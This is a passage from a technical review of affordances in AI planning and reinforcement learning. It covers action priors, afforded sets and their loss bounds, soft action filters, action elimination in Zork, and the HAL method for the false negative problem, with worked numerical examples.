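| dig for gold | 17.6 s, −6.5 | 31.9 s, −6.5 | 33.1 s, −12.7 |
| smelt gold | 45.1 s, −8.6 | 72.6 s, −8.6 | 7.5 s, −9.8 |
| get past a wall | 68.7 s, −56.0 | 96.5 s, −34.5 | 80.5 s, −15.8 |
| cross a trench | 53.1 s, −8.1 | 35.9 s, −8.2 | 57.9 s, −8.7 |
| cross open ground | 877.0 s, −82.6 | 505.3 s, −44.9 | 246.0 s, −7.8 |

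The times are noisy because the computers differed in speed, and checking the features also takes time. Counted in Bellman updates, the averages were 34,694 without a prior, 24,804 with the handwritten one and 14,288 with the learned one. Abel and colleagues give the average cost of a plan as 36.4, 22.7 and 10.6 in the same order. (The rows of the table average to slightly different figures, with the same ranking.)

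Most of the improvement in reward comes from two goals, the wall and the open ground. For these, the planner without a prior often reached its limit of 1,000 simulated runs before finding a good plan. For the other three goals it already planned well, and the learned prior made its plans slightly worse for two and much worse for digging. Abel and colleagues found that the prior had removed "destroy" in some states where destroying a block was the best move. More planning time cannot fix this error, because the planner never tries an action the prior has removed.

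Priors also worked well with options. When experts supplied options, such as walking forward until the agent hits a wall, the planner found better plans but did almost as much work, since it had more choices at every step. Adding the learned prior cut its updates from 26,663 to 9,675. Abel's project repeated the basic comparison in worlds of one to ten million states, with a single type of goal, six features and a different learning method (logistic regression). Planning time fell from about eight minutes to just over one.

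The kitchen experiment used only handwritten priors. A two-armed robot had to help a person make brownies by choosing useful actions, such as handing over a tool. The bowls, tools and ingredients gave the problem about 47 million states. Abel and colleagues split the recipe into three stages and specified which objects mattered in each, for example that a whisk was only for wet ingredients. For the dry ingredients, the planner without a prior reached its limit after 56 seconds and returned a plan with a reward of −123. With the prior, it took 10 seconds and returned a plan with a reward of −6.5. The gap in reward was about as large in the other two stages.

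On the real robot, the system fetched a wooden spoon after detecting the cocoa container and a whisk after detecting the eggs. It once failed to grasp the spoon, detected no change in the scene and tried again. This shows that the planner can run on a robot, but the timings compare only planning and don't measure how often the physical actions succeeded.

### Learning what actions do to objects

Robots can also learn about objects without any goal. In *Modeling Affordances using Bayesian networks* (2007), Montesano, Lopes and colleagues had a humanoid robot learn how its actions, the features of objects and the resulting effects depend on one another by interacting with the objects around it. The journal version, *Learning Object Affordances*, appeared in 2008.

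A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which arrows run between variables. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In a simple network for the arm, arrows run from the action and the object's width to the effect. Suppose the arm has tried to lift and to push narrow objects (under 8 cm) and wide ones, 20 times each. These counts are invented:

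| Object | Action | Rises | Slides | Stays put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| narrow | lift | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| narrow | push | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| wide | lift | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| wide | push | 0 | 14 | 6 |

The arm predicts an effect by reading along a row. If it tries to lift the 5 cm block, the block will rise with probability 17/20 = 0.85. It chooses an action by comparing the entries in the column for the desired effect. To slide the pot, it should push, because pushing works 70% of the time and a failed lift moves the pot only 25% of the time.

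The arm can also use the same table to work out what someone else did. If the block slid and both actions were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a push is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. In *Affordance-based imitation learning in robots*, Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2007) used a learned model in this way to recognise a person's demonstration and infer the task that the robot should copy. They also discuss how an inaccurate model affects recognition.

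The network also keeps the tables small. If red and blue objects behave alike, the learner can leave out the arrow from colour to effect, and the arm doesn't need separate trials for each colour. Montesano and colleagues report that their model can handle irrelevant and redundant information of this kind.

For wide objects, the "rises" column is zero in all 40 trials. These zeros cover only the actions the arm tried, with the skill it had at the time. With the lid off, the arm might still lift the pot by pinching its rim, an action that isn't in the table. An agent that treated the zeros as a prior on achievable tasks would give up on lifting the pot.

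### Possible or useful?

Lopes and colleagues call their model "task independent", and the same table applies whether the arm's goal is to slide the pot or keep it still. Abel's prior depends on the goal by design. When the agent is trying to smelt gold, the prior gives a low probability to destroying a block of grass, although the agent could destroy it. A low probability in Abel's prior can therefore mean either that an action is impossible or that it doesn't help.

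There is a good case for mixing possibility and usefulness in planning, because many more actions are possible than useful. In the brownie kitchen, the robot could reach for the soy sauce at any moment, so a filter that removed only impossible actions would leave most of the search. Fikes and Nilsson had turned from applicable operators to relevant ones for the same reason. Usefulness is also easier to learn from solved problems, because each optimal policy labels every action in every state it covers, and there is no need to find out why an attempt failed. Finally, the prior takes the goal as an explicit input, so "not useful for smelting" need not be confused with "impossible".

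This mixture misleads an agent that uses the prior to judge which tasks it can achieve. An action that is optimal for some goal must normally be possible, since every step is penalized and a step that changes nothing is wasted. But a possible action need not be optimal for any goal, so only high values are evidence about which tasks are achievable. The problem is worse for a new type of goal, because if no handwritten rule mentions it, the 2014 procedure returns an empty set of actions, and the agent can't tell this case from one in which no action is possible.

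Langley, Sridharan and Meadows, in *Represention, Use, and Acquisition of Affordances in Cognitive Systems*, use affordances in planning both to propose actions and to evaluate them. Suppose an agent wants a nail in a wall and has a hatchet and a screwdriver. The agent proposes only the hatchet, because it can drive a nail with the flat side of the hatchet's head but not with the screwdriver. If a shoe is also available, the agent can propose that too, but it rates the hatchet higher because the hatchet better fits the conditions for hammering. Langley and colleagues treat affordances as matters of degree, which can reflect time and effort as well as the chance of success.

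Like Gibson, they make the agent part of the definition, and they found that AI and robotics papers rarely included the agent's features, such as its strength. PUSHABLE(BOX1) lacks this information. They did not test any system built on their theoretical proposal.

### The designer's list

All of these planners depend on categories that people chose in advance. Fikes and Nilsson declared the boxes pushable, Diuk and colleagues supplied the class of walls, and Abel and colleagues supplied the 51 features. If someone puts a jar with a screw top on the arm's table and the designer's list has no class for it, the program may treat it as a block. It then lacks the pair (jar, open) and can't plan any task that involves putting something in the jar. A list can also include actions that aren't possible. If it describes all drawers as openable, the program will plan to put the block in a locked one.

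Robots that learn from their own trials depend less on such lists. *Predicting future object states using learned affordances* describes a robot that records what it perceived, what it did and what happened, then builds symbolic planning operators from these records. Someone still has to choose the behaviours the robot tries and decide what counts as an object. Khetarpal and colleagues' 2020 definition does not need objects, because it attaches affordances to states and actions.

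## How can an affordance be defined for any decision problem, and what does planning with it guarantee?

Khetarpal and colleagues (2020) count an action as successful if it brings about its intended outcome, whatever the reward. They make this precise by measuring the gap between the action's actual and intended outcomes.

### Intents and the afforded set

The outcome an action should have is its *intent*. Formally, the intent I_a of action a is a function that gives, for each state s, a probability distribution over next states. If the action is "pick up" and the block is on the table, the intent might put all its probability on the state in which the block is in the gripper. The real outcome also has a distribution, P(· | s, a), which is part of the MDP. The *total variation distance* measures the gap between the two:

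d = ½ Σ | I_a(s′ | s) − P(s′ | s, a) |

The sum runs over all next states s′. The distance d is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. An action satisfies its intent to degree ε in state s if d is at most ε, so a smaller ε is stricter.

In the invented counts from the Bayesian-network example, a narrow object rose 17 times, slid twice and stayed put once in 20 attempts to lift it. If the intent is that the object rises for certain, d = ½(0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.15. Whenever an intent puts all its probability on one outcome, d is the probability that something else happens. No attempt to lift a wide object succeeded, so d = 1 for wide objects.

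The *afforded set* contains every state-action pair in which the action satisfies its intent to degree ε. It includes lifting a narrow object when ε = 0.2 but not when ε = 0.1. When ε = 1, it includes every pair, because no distance exceeds 1.

Khetarpal and colleagues illustrate the definition with a room divided into square cells. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. If the intent is any change of position, the afforded set contains every pair except the moves into walls. If the intent is to end up one cell to the left, the set contains only the action "left", in every cell except those along the left wall. If an unblocked move works only 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in place, d is 0.2 for an unblocked move and 1 for a move into a wall. The afforded set then stays the same for any ε from 0.2 to just below 1, and is empty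 for any smaller ε.

In an MDP, the gripper counts as part of the environment, so a wider gripper would add grasping the pot round its body to the afforded set. An agent can also reuse an intent in new surroundings. For example, "move left" means the same in a room of any size. The affordances that Khetarpal and colleagues' program learned for a given intent held across grids with different sizes and wall positions.

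A designer or a planner has to supply the intents, or the agent has to learn them over time, and the choice of intents affects what counts as afforded. In the same invented counts, trying to lift a wide object made it slide in 5 of 20 attempts, so d is 1 for the intent "the object rises" and 0.75 for the intent "the object slides". An action outside the afforded set fails to produce the intended effect, though it may still do something else.

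### What planning with intents can cost

An intent is also a prediction, so an agent can plan with intents instead of a learned model. It acts as if every action had exactly its intended effect, works out the best policy for that simplified world, and then follows this policy in the real one. Khetarpal and colleagues' Theorem 1 limits how much return the agent can lose this way, compared with the best policy:

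loss ≤ 2εγRmax / (1 − γ)²

Rmax is the largest reward available in one step, rewards are never negative, and ε is the largest distance between intent and reality over all state-action pairs. (The theorem leaves out the ½ in the distance, but its bound also holds with the ½.)

The formula adds up the errors from each step. In one step, an intent that is wrong by ε makes the agent misjudge the value of what follows by at most ε × γRmax/(1 − γ), since no future is worth more than Rmax/(1 − γ). Such errors can occur at every later step, and with discounting they total at most 1/(1 − γ) times the error of one step. The factor of 2 arises because the agent can both undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it picks.

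With γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 2 × 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.01 = 9, and the largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. So if every action has its intended effect to within 5%, the theorem guarantees only that the agent loses at most nine tenths of the largest possible return. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, ε would have to be below about 0.0056.

The bound loosens as the discount factor γ approaches 1. It equals 2εγ/(1 − γ) as a share of the largest possible return. With ε = 0.05, that is 10% for γ = 0.5, 90% for γ = 0.9 and 990% for γ = 0.99, where the bound rules out nothing.

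Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound, which describes the worst case. In one experiment, an agent crossed the grid from the bottom left corner to a goal in the top right, and each move failed with a fixed probability. When that probability was zero, the intents matched what the moves did and the agent lost nothing. When moves could fail, its loss tended to grow as Khetarpal and colleagues required actions to be more reliable. The growth was uneven because a stricter requirement leaves the agent with more accurate intents but fewer moves.

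### Learning a model of the afforded pairs only

The agent may instead estimate the transition probabilities from its own experience and then plan as if the estimates were correct. Theorem 2 concerns an agent that does this only for afforded pairs and treats all other pairs as impossible. Its model is a *partial model*, which makes predictions for some states and actions and none for the rest. With probability at least 1 − δ,

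loss ≤ 2Rmax/(1 − γ)² × ( 2γε + √( log(2 |AF| |Π| / δ) / 2n ) )

|AF| is the number of afforded pairs, and n is the number of samples behind each estimate. |Π| counts the policies that could turn out to be optimal if only afforded actions existed, plus the policy that really is optimal. The square root is the error that comes from having limited data. It shrinks as n grows, and it is smaller when the agent has fewer pairs to estimate and fewer policies to choose among.

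A problem with 100 states and ten actions per state has at most 10¹⁰⁰ policies that pick one action per state. With γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and δ = 0.05, n has to be about 4.8 million for the data part of the bound to fall to 1. If the afforded set leaves two actions per state, there are about 2¹⁰⁰ policies, and 1.6 million samples are enough. Neither number is practical, but affordances cut the requirement by two thirds. Khetarpal and colleagues conclude that the best size of the afforded set grows with the amount of data.

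### Which pairs does ε cover?

The usefulness of Theorem 2 depends on whether ε covers only the state-action pairs the agent keeps or also the ones it drops. A case with two actions shows why. Khetarpal and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their definitions.

Put the pot in the middle of the table. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step that begins with the pot at the back of the table, and otherwise 0. Again γ = 0.9. The arm can do two things:

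- **Wait.** The intent is that nothing changes, and nothing does, so d = 0.
- **Lift the pot round its body.** The intent is that the pot ends up in the gripper. The pot is too wide, and the attempt always pushes it to the back, where it stays. So d = 1.

The best policy is to try to lift the pot once and then wait. Its return is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. But with any ε below 1, the afforded set leaves out lifting the pot from the middle. The agent then waits forever and earns nothing, so its loss is 9.

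Suppose ε covers only the kept pairs. Their intents hold exactly, so ε = 0 and only the data part of the bound remains. With a million samples and δ = 0.05, the bound is below 0.4, and with unlimited data it goes to zero. But the real loss stays at 9 however much data the agent collects, so the theorem would be false.

If ε instead covers every pair, including the dropped one, then ε = 1 and the bound is at least 200 × 2 × 0.9 = 360. This bound is true but useless, because no policy can lose more than 10.

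In their main text, Khetarpal and colleagues introduce ε as the threshold that determines which state-action pairs are afforded, which suggests that ε covers only those pairs. Their appendix proof requires ε to cover all pairs, because it applies Theorem 1 to one of the four parts of the loss, and in that theorem ε is the maximum over all states and actions. Another step in the proof evaluates a policy in the partial model, although that policy may use actions outside the afforded set, for which the partial model has no predictions.

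The case also casts doubt on where the trade-off comes from. If the intents stay fixed and the threshold gets stricter, the afforded set and the number of policies both shrink, while ε either shrinks too (if it covers only kept pairs) or stays the same (if it covers all of them). The bound is therefore always tightest at the strictest threshold that still leaves an action in every state, not at an intermediate set size. An intermediate size can still be best in practice because dropping actions can remove good ones, but the bound has no term for this.

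Adding the term corrects the theorem. The agent's loss is at most the gap between the best policy overall and the best policy that uses only kept actions, plus the bound with ε measured over kept pairs. In the pot example, the gap is 9 and the rest goes to zero with enough data. More data can't reduce the gap, because the agent never collects data on the actions it has dropped.

The example shows that the afforded set can leave out tasks the agent can achieve. The agent can get the pot to the back of the table in one move, but nothing in the afforded set indicates this, because the intent covers only one of the things the action might do. If the designer had also listed "the pot moves to the back" as an intent of the lifting action, the pair would have stayed in the set. Khetarpal and colleagues come close to this problem when they suggest that future work could model the long-term side effects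 of actions that match none of the intents.

### What the 2020 experiments measured

Khetarpal and colleagues tested planning speed on grids from 7 to 25 cells a side, some a single open room and others with walls that restricted the paths through them. Moves failed half the time, sending the agent to a random neighbouring cell. They planned with value iteration, which applies Bellman updates to every state until the values stop changing. Planning finished sooner with the afforded set, and the difference was clearest on grids larger than 15 cells a side.

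A second test, on a 19 × 19 grid with walls, varied the amount of data. A move's chance of working ranged from 10% to 100%, depending on the state. The agent learned from *trajectories* of ten random moves, each starting from a random cell. With 25 to 200 trajectories, the agent's loss was smallest when the afforded set was of intermediate size. A very strict set removed moves the agent needed, and a very loose one included many moves it had hardly tried. With more data, larger sets became better.

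These amounts of data are small for the size of the grid. Twenty-five trajectories contain 250 moves, and a 19 × 19 grid has up to 1,444 pairs of cell and move, so the agent had never tried most of them. Its model assumed that an untried move was equally likely to lead to any cell. An afforded set helps by removing pairs the agent knows nothing about.

In this test, however, the program computed the afforded set from the grid's true transition probabilities, so the experiment measures how much a correct afforded set helps an agent with little data. An agent that had to learn its afforded set from the same 250 moves would do worse, but the test doesn't measure how much worse.

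Khetarpal and colleagues did learn affordances in another experiment. An agent moved around a square, 2 units a side, with an impassable wall dividing it in two. Each action was a displacement of up to 0.5 in each direction, and the agent landed near the intended spot, with random error. If a move would have crossed the wall, the agent stayed where it was. The four intents were to move right, left, up and down by more than a minimum distance.

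A small neural network learned to predict whether each action would complete each intent from each position. The designers supplied a function that labelled every recorded move as completing an intent or not. The network learned that a push to the right never succeeds next to the wall. A second network learned to predict where the agent would land, training only on moves that the first network predicted would complete some intent. For comparison, Khetarpal and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the moves.

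The two kinds of model reached similar error during training, but they behaved differently next to the wall:

| Displacement | Ordinary model | Model with affordances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 away from the wall | wrong or offset in 2 of 5 training runs | nearly perfect in all 5 |
| 0.2 into the wall | spreads its prediction along the wall | makes no prediction, because the classifier rejects the action |
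| 0.75 away from the wall (longer than any in training) | good in 1 of 5 runs | reasonable in all 5 |
| 0.75 into the wall | predicts that the agent passes through | makes no prediction |

The ordinary model has to learn that the agent moves by the displacement unless a wall is in the way. The partial model has to learn only that the agent moves by the displacement, because the classifier handles the exceptions. This simpler rule extends more easily to displacements outside the training data. In a further test, both models received the action as input but not the agent's position, so neither could learn where the wall was. The affordance model's average error in predicting the displacement was 0.038, compared with 0.065 for the ordinary model.

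This is the best evidence in the 2020 work that knowing what is possible helps an agent learn, but it comes from a very small world in which the intents fit the physics exactly. Moving in a direction also takes no skill, so a failed move next to the wall means that the move is impossible.

### Actions that last several steps

Robots rarely have to choose between single moves. In *Temporally Abstract Partial Models*, Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) extended the definition to options, which are multi-step actions with their own policies. An option's intent is a probability distribution over whole trajectories, or sequences of states and actions. In practice, they expect most useful intents to concern where the option ends and perhaps how long it takes. A state-option pair belongs to the afforded set if the intended distribution is close enough to the real one.

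For intents about the end of an option, the bound on the loss has the same form as Theorem 1, with γ replaced by the discount over a whole option and Rmax by the most reward the agent can collect during one option. If every option lasts exactly five steps and γ = 0.9 per step, the discount over an option is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and the agent collects at most about 4.1 per option. With ε = 0.05, the bound falls from 9 to about 1.4, because the agent makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to rely on a wrong prediction.

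That comparison is too favorable to options because it assumes that a five-step option is as reliable as a one-step action. If each of the five steps goes wrong 5% of the time, the option can miss its intent up to 23% of the time. The bound is then about 6.5, which is still lower than 9.

Another theorem shows that the number of samples an agent needs to estimate the value of its options to a given accuracy is proportional to the size of the afforded set, rather than to the number of all state-option pairs. However, the theorem does not guarantee an error below 2εγ/(1 − γ)², which for single steps with the numbers above is again 9. The appendix also takes ε as the maximum over all pairs, so the difficulty with dropped actions carries over from 2020.

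Khetarpal and colleagues tested the idea on the 5 × 5 version of Taxi, the passenger-delivery problem that Diuk and colleagues had used. The agent loses 1 point per step, earns 20 for a correct drop-off, and loses 10 for a wrong one. It had 75 ready-made options, three for each of the 25 cells: drive there, pick up a passenger there, or drop one off there. With 500 states, that makes 37,500 state-option pairs.

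They compared this full set with two smaller ones. Leaving out the options that only drive somewhere gave 25,000 pairs, and keeping only pick-ups and drops at the four marked locations gave 4,000. The set of 25,000 made no noticeable difference. The set of 4,000 let the agent reach a high success rate with much less data, but only if it used the set when collecting data and training its model. An agent that trained its model on all the pairs and used the set of 4,000 only for planning did no better than one without affordances. In this problem the quality of the model limited success, and choosing among fewer options could not make up for a poor model.

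The agent then learned the afforded set for itself from eight intents: having the passenger on board at each of the four locations, and having dropped the passenger off at each of them. Its set had about 2,000 pairs, half as many as the designers had chosen, and it learned even faster.

These gains come largely from leaving out options that the taxi could carry out but that don't help with the present job, such as driving to an empty cell in the middle of the grid. The intents don't mention reward, but the designers chose them with the job in mind, so the afforded set works much like Abel's goal-based prior. If the passenger asked for a fifth destination, the set of 4,000 would contain no option that drops anyone there, although the taxi could do it.

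For options, the afforded set also depends on skill, because an option's outcome depends on its policy. If the policy for the arm's "open the drawer" option misses the handle, the outcome is far from the intent and the state-option pair falls outside the afforded set. The set therefore reflects what the agent's existing option policies can do, rather than what a better policy could achieve. This caused no trouble in Taxi, because the options had been trained in advance by value iteration.

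### Affordances that hold across tasks

An agent that meets many tasks needs to know which affordances it can rely on in the next one. In 2026, Khetarpal and colleagues proposed a definition for this. Suppose that tasks come at random from some distribution. An afforded set is *robust* to that distribution at level δ if, for every pair in the set, the probability of drawing a task in which the option misses its intent by ζ or more is at most δ. (ζ plays the role of ε.)

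Suppose the arm works in many kitchens, and the drawer is locked in 3% of them. Then (drawer, open) is robust at δ = 0.05 but not at δ = 0.01. This is close to a prior on actions, because the probability that the drawer will open is about 0.97 before the arm has touched anything in a new kitchen. But a task may need several actions. If a plan uses six options and each is robust at δ = 0.05, the probability that at least one fails in a new kitchen could be as high as 30%. Robustness also depends on the distribution of environments. In an office where people lock 40% of the drawers, (drawer, open) is not robust at δ = 0.05.

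### Keeping a chance for actions the filter would drop

The pot example depended on an action that the agent could never try. *The Paradox of Choice* (2022) distinguishes two ways to narrow a choice among options. Affordances can act as *hard attention*, which allows only certain options, while *soft attention* gives preferences over all of them. An *action mask*, a filter that removes actions before the agent chooses, is a form of hard attention.

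The 2026 paper by Khetarpal and colleagues includes a theorem about a softer filter. An agent might search for a way to complete a task by drawing random sequences of L actions until one works. If only one sequence works, an agent choosing from all n actions needs nᴸ draws on average. An agent choosing only from the k actions its affordances pick out needs kᴸ draws on average if the working sequence uses only those actions, and otherwise never succeeds.

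Their correction reserves a small probability c for the dropped actions. At each step, the agent draws each kept action with probability (1 − c)/k and each dropped action with probability c/(n − k).

Suppose there are 100 actions, the agent keeps ten, and the task takes five steps. With c = 0.1, each kept action has probability 0.09 and each dropped one about 0.0011. If the task needs only kept actions, the probability of drawing the right sequence is 0.09⁵, so the agent needs about 170,000 tries on average. If one of the five actions was dropped, the probability is 0.09⁴ × 0.0011, and the average rises to about 14 million tries. Without any prior, it is 100⁵, or 10 billion.

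The right value of c depends on how many needed actions are missing, which the agent doesn't know. So Khetarpal and colleagues have the agent pick c at random before each sequence, from 2L + 3 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. Their theorem guarantees that this takes at most e(2L + 3) times as many tries as the best fixed c would for each task, where e ≈ 2.718. For five steps the factor is about 35. Working out the averages exactly for the example gives much smaller penalties:

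| Needed actions missing from the kept set | Hard filter | c = 0.1 | Random c | No prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100,000 | 170,000 | 510,000 | 10 billion |
| one | never | 14 million | 30 million | 10 billion |
| two | never | 1.1 billion | 530 million | 10 billion |
| three | never | 90 billion | 4.7 billion | 10 billion |

Reserving 10% adds little time when the affordances are right and lets the agent still succeed when one is missing. But a bad prior can be worse than none. When three of the five needed actions are missing, the agent takes nine times as long with c = 0.1 as it does drawing all actions equally. Drawing c at random protects against this, but it is also slower than having no prior once four actions are missing.

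The theorem applies to blind search, in which the agent learns nothing from a failed sequence. Real planners use partial progress, so they would need far fewer tries in every column. But Khetarpal and colleagues found that wrong affordances made a planner with a limited search budget fail completely in a block-stacking simulation, even though it had a perfect model of the world.

A soft filter also lets the agent learn from failure. With a hard filter, a billion failed sequences may mean that the task is impossible or that the filter has removed an action the task requires. When the agent draws c at random, each sequence of five actions turns up at least once in about 30 billion tries on average. After several hundred billion failures, the agent could be nearly certain that no sequence of five reliably completes the task. But this would rule out only sequences of the options it has, carried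 out with its present skill.

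## How can an agent learn what is possible when failure may only mean lack of skill?

An agent can learn which actions its surroundings afford by labelling each attempt according to whether it had the intended result and training a classifier on the labels, as Khetarpal and colleagues did in 2020. This works for actions that take one step and no skill, such as the moves near a wall in their work. But an untrained robot arm fails at almost everything, including opening drawers it could open after practice. If it treats those failures as proof that the drawers don't open, it may never try them again.

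### When a failure is conclusive

Some environments report why an attempt failed. In Zork, a text adventure from the late 1970s, a player who tries to climb a tree where there is none gets a reply saying there is no tree to climb. Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, turned such replies into an *elimination signal*, which is 1 when a command was pointless and 0 otherwise. One neural network learned to predict the signal for each command. A second learned the expected return of each command that was not eliminated.

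The agent drops a command only if

e − w > ℓ

where e is the predicted signal, w is the uncertainty of the prediction, and ℓ is the highest average signal that a worthwhile command can have. In the experiments, ℓ was 0.6. Suppose the game has refused "take lamp" in a few similar scenes, so that e = 0.9 and w = 0.5. The difference is 0.4, and the command stays available. After more refusals, w falls to 0.2, the difference rises to 0.7, and the agent drops the command. Zahavy and colleagues prove that, if the signal depends linearly on the features of the state, this rule will very probably never drop a worthwhile command. (In the experiments they fixed a constant that the proof allows to grow, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them.)

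The benefit of eliminating commands grew with the number of useless ones. In a short quest with 209 commands, an ordinary agent did as well as the eliminating agent. With 309 commands and the same limit of 100 steps per attempt, the eliminating agent learned considerably faster. In a longer quest, it had 215 commands and did about as well as an agent limited to 35 relevant ones. In the full game, with 1,227 commands, its best score averaged 16 out of a possible 350 points. An earlier program had scored 8.8 with about 500 commands.

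Formally, the signal marks actions that are not useful, meaning that no optimal policy would choose them. In Zork, most refusals mean that a command is impossible at that moment. In a small grid test, however, the "invalid" moves still worked half the time, compared with three quarters of the time for valid ones, so the agent learned to drop actions that were possible but inferior.

When failures are conclusive, an agent can also, in theory, learn what is possible from few mistakes. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, study an agent that learns which actions are valid (its action mask) while it learns its policy. After each attempt, the agent sees an exact score, which is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights. The score's sign determines whether the action is valid. A sensible agent then makes at most d mistakes, however many states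 and actions there are. If ten features determined which grasps work, a robot arm learning this way would fail at most ten times.

The order of the attempts still matters. Reboul and colleagues describe an agent that faces many doors, one of which leads straight to the best reward. Some of the others lead to a corridor that gives almost as much reward and ends where the agent can test the remaining doors with little loss of reward. An optimistic agent assumes that every untried door might be the best one, so it never takes the corridor and loses a whole episode's reward at each invalid door. Reboul and colleagues' alternative algorithm plans where to gather information.

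### The false negative problem

Reports of this kind are rarely available for long tasks. Suppose an arm tries to open drawers in 1,000 scenes, and half the drawers are locked. Its early policy opens an unlocked drawer only 5% of the time, so it records 25 successes and 975 failures, 475 of them on unlocked drawers. Even if the arm can see which drawers are locked, a classifier trained on these records will predict about a 0.05 probability of opening an unlocked drawer. If the agent then rules out actions with a predicted probability below 0.5, it stops trying drawers, gets no more practice, and never corrects the error.

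An agent may fail at a possible task only because it lacks the skill. Costales, Iqbal and Sha (2022), in *Possibility Before Utility*, call this the false negative problem. It arises because success labels measure the agent's competence when it needs to learn what is achievable.

Hierarchical Affordance Learning (HAL) starts from a list of *milestones*, which are subtasks such as "drawer open" or "block in gripper". The designer supplies the list and a signal that marks when the agent has completed one. A high-level chooser picks a milestone, and a low-level goal-conditioned policy tries to reach it for up to 50 steps. The milestone signals train the low-level policy, and the reward for the whole task trains the chooser.

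Costales and colleagues define a state as affording a milestone if the agent could reach that milestone without completing any other one first. If "block in drawer" is a third milestone in the tabletop scene, the starting state affords opening the drawer and lifting the block. It doesn't afford putting the block in the drawer, which is achievable only after other milestones. Unlike the afforded sets for options, this definition doesn't depend on the agent's current skill.

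HAL learns this classification from the agent's own attempts:

1. If the agent reaches a milestone, every state since it began the attempt becomes a positive example for that milestone, provided that it reached no other one on the way. This holds even if it was aiming at something else.
2. If the agent doesn't reach a milestone, the states it passed through become doubtful negative examples.
3. A filter throws out doubtful examples that closely resemble positive ones.
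4. The classifier trains on what remains.

The filter needs a measure of resemblance that ignores irrelevant differences, such as where the arm happens to be. HAL gets one from the fact that affordances seldom change between milestones. Two states a few steps apart, with no milestone between them, probably afford the same things. A neural network z therefore learns to represent each state as a list of numbers, by minimising

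max(0, ‖z(a) − z(p)‖² − ‖z(a) − z(n)‖² + α)

Here a is a randomly chosen state, p is a state shortly before or after it in the same stretch between milestones, and n is a state from another stretch. Training pulls a and p together and pushes n away until n is farther from a than p is, by at least the margin α. States with a shut drawer and the block on the table should end up near one another, wherever the arm is. Sometimes n will come from the same situation in another episode, which adds noise.

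The program then measures the distance from each doubtful example to the nearest positive one, and compares it with the usual distance between positive examples. Suppose the usual distance is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The cut-off, set near the 90th percentile, would be about 0.33. If a failed attempt to open the drawer lies 0.1 from a success, the program discards it, because the failure is probably due to poor skill. If the attempt lies 2.0 away, the program keeps it as evidence that the drawer doesn't open from there.

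This filter can catch only failures in situations that resemble past successes. If the arm has opened drawers with bar handles but never one with a knob, its failures with knobs can stay in the data as true negatives. HAL also doesn't train the classifier for a milestone until the agent has reached that milestone at least once. In practice, the classifier learns whether something has ever worked in a similar situation. That is better evidence of what is achievable than the average success rate, but it can still lead to underestimates.

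In the last step, the chooser masks every milestone the classifier rejects by setting its value to minus infinity, then picks the remaining milestone with the highest value. At the start of training, it instead chooses entirely at random, 80% of the time among afforded milestones and 20% among all milestones. By the end, it still chooses among all milestones 5% of the time, so the agent occasionally retries one it has wrongly ruled out.

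*Efficient Learning of High Level Plans from Play* (2023) does not use failure labels. Its method learns from play data which actions are possible in each state and uses the result as a hard filter. An action that nobody tried during play may then look the same as an impossible one.

### Crafting and Treasure

Costales and colleagues tested HAL in two grid worlds. In Crafting, which imitates Minecraft, the agent collects wood and stone, makes tools, and uses them to reach deeper materials such as iron. In Treasure, the agent finds keys and places a weight on a sensor to open the doors that block its way to a chest. It can carry only one object at a time, so it has to choose the one it can use next.

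In both worlds, HAL did much better than the strongest baseline and only slightly worse than an "oracle" version that used the true affordances as its mask. The baseline had the same two levels and the same milestone signals but no mask. It could also treat an attempt that reached the wrong milestone as a successful example for the milestone it did reach. Without the filter, HAL learned unstably in Treasure because it ruled out too many milestones. In Crafting, the filter made the mask more accurate but mattered much less for success. The embedding may matter more as a measure of distance than as an input to the classifier, since a version whose classifier used the raw state, with the filter still in place, also reached a 100% success rate in Treasure.

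The designer's list of milestones does not have to be complete. When Costales and colleagues removed one milestone at random from the Crafting list, HAL did about as well as before. With four missing, it still did better than the baseline with the full list, but with five missing, its performance dropped. Given twice as much training on those shortened lists, HAL reached 97% success on at least one of them, while the baseline's best was about 70%.

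In another test, items randomly vanished from the agent's inventory. A program that tracked only completed subtasks would treat a lost pickaxe as still available, whereas HAL's classifier uses the present state. With a 1 in 100 chance of a loss at each step, the baseline's success rate halved, while HAL's eventually recovered to its normal level. At 1 in 50, HAL did about as well as the baseline did with no losses.

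When Costales and colleagues removed the task reward and left only the milestone signals, HAL chose mostly at random among afforded milestones, while the baseline chose at random among all of them. After a million steps, HAL reached the deep milestones in Crafting more reliably, but the baseline was slightly better at shallow ones, such as making a wooden pickaxe or a furnace. Costales and colleagues suggest that the baseline got more practice at these because it failed to get any further. A mask therefore changes which skills an agent practises, and the agent can learn some of them less well as a result.

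### Why a mask helps early in learning

A mask cannot help a chooser whose value estimates are already correct. Suppose that opening the drawer is worth 0.80 at the start. Trying to put the block into the shut drawer wastes 50 steps and changes nothing, so with γ = 0.99 it is worth at most 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.80, or about 0.48. The chooser therefore opens the drawer even without a mask. An accurate mask removes only choices it would reject anyway, and an inaccurate one may remove the best choice.

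Before training, however, the chooser's values are uninformative. The task reward arrives only after the last milestone, so the values of earlier choices improve gradually. The classifier can start learning from the first milestone the agent reaches. Costales and colleagues conclude that HAL benefits from learning a useful mask before the values are right. Throughout training, the mask changed the chooser's preferred milestone about 60% of the time.

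Zahavy and colleagues explain why values are slow to expose a useless action. If an action does nothing, the agent can still take the best action one step later, so with γ = 0.99 the useless action is worth 99% as much as the best one. Only a very accurate estimate can tell them apart. According to a theoretical lower bound, the number of samples needed for each such state-action pair is proportional to

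1 / (V\*² (1 − γ)⁵)

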